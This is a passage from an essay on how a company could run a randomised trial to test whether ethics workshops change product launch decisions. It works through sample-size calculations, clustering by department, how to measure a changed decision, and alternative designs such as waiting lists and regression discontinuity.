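Suppose a company runs a randomised experiment, of the kind already mentioned, to test whether an ethics workshop changes launch decisions. It draws lots to decide which product teams hold one, then counts how many teams have a launch delayed, restricted or cancelled by someone with authority because of a possible harm. To use invented figures, this happens to 10% of teams without a workshop, and the company hopes a workshop will raise the share to 25%.

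Chance alone will produce some difference between the two groups, so the company needs enough teams to tell a real effect from luck. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist, and want an 80% chance, called the power of the trial, of detecting one that does. The number of teams needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

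Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of teams with a changed decision in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The term in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the company hopes to see. With shares of 10% and 25%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0225, or about 97 teams in each group. The company would expect roughly 10 changed decisions in one group and 24 in the other.

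A trial with only 35 teams per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the workshop raises the share to about 37%, nearly four times the starting rate. It would miss a real rise to 25% about six times out of ten. The observed gap would usually have to exceed 17 percentage points to look convincing, so a small trial that did find an effect would tend to exaggerate it.

A trial in real companies would need more than 97 teams in each group. Teams in one department share managers and talk to each other, so it is safer to randomise whole departments. But teams in the same department also tend to behave alike, so each one provides less information. If each department has five teams and the correlation between their results is 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.2, to about 117 teams in each group. By comparison, the analysis of Google's programme covered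 just over 70 workshops.

### Can anyone count a changed decision?

Changes in decisions are harder to measure than exam results. Berman and colleagues point out that the field has not agreed on how to measure what a tool should change, or on what a control group would be. Teams also reconsider launches for several reasons at once, and a manager can describe the same delay as an ethical precaution or a scheduling problem.

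Many of these problems are manageable if the company defines what counts as a change before it randomly assigns teams to workshops. It could count only changes recorded, with a written reason, in the system it uses to approve launches, and ask people who do not know which teams held a workshop to classify the reasons. It should not use workshop notes to count changes, because teams that attended would have more notes. The control group could spend the same number of hours on an ordinary launch review, which would separate the effect of the ethical discussion from that of having another meeting.

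Timing is a harder problem. A good workshop early in a project might lead the pharmacy team to buy better recordings at once, leaving no reason to delay the launch, and the company would count this success as a failure. It should therefore compare the final product with the plan that existed when it drew lots, and include design changes made along the way. The people classifying the changes would then have more work and more disagreements.

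Changing more decisions is not always better, since an ethical warning can lead managers to drop a fairer system. Independent readers could judge whether each change was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Berman and colleagues also warn, from experience in education, that a single measure can stop reflecting what it is meant to measure, as when teaching raises test scores more than it improves learning. Token changes would be less likely to make a programme look effective if a trial also counted unanswered concerns and complaints after launch.

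### Would a company agree?

Technology companies routinely run randomised tests of features on their users, so they already know the method. They have less reason to want to know whether the workshops work. A finding that the workshops do nothing would embarrass whoever runs them, and a finding that they work would mean more delayed launches. Lawyers may worry about a document showing that the company left half its teams without a precaution.

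A waiting list provides a comparison group without permanently denying any team the workshop. If facilitators can reach only 40 teams in a quarter, drawing lots is a fair way to choose which teams go first, and the others serve as the comparison until their turn. The comparison ends when the waiting teams attend, so evaluators can use it to measure effects on launch decisions but not on lasting routines.

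Since few companies have 200 suitable teams, several would have to run the same workshop and pool their results. They would need a common definition of a changed decision and someone trustworthy to hold the data, which could be an embedded assessor. Even under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, an assessor might be able to publish counts from a launch-approval system without formal confirmation, because the counts do not depend on an employee's testimony.

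If a company refuses to assign workshops by lot, researchers can sometimes use its own rules instead. Suppose it requires a workshop for any product that scores 60 or more on a risk questionnaire. Products that score 59 and 61 should be almost equally risky, so the workshop would probably explain a sudden jump in changed decisions at 60. This method, called regression discontinuity, fails if teams learn to adjust their answers to score 59. Researchers could also compare changes in a department that introduces workshops with changes over the same period in a similar department that does not, much as Kalev and colleagues compared workplaces over time. Either method would need even more teams than the trial, or data from several years, and the company would still have to give researchers access to its records.
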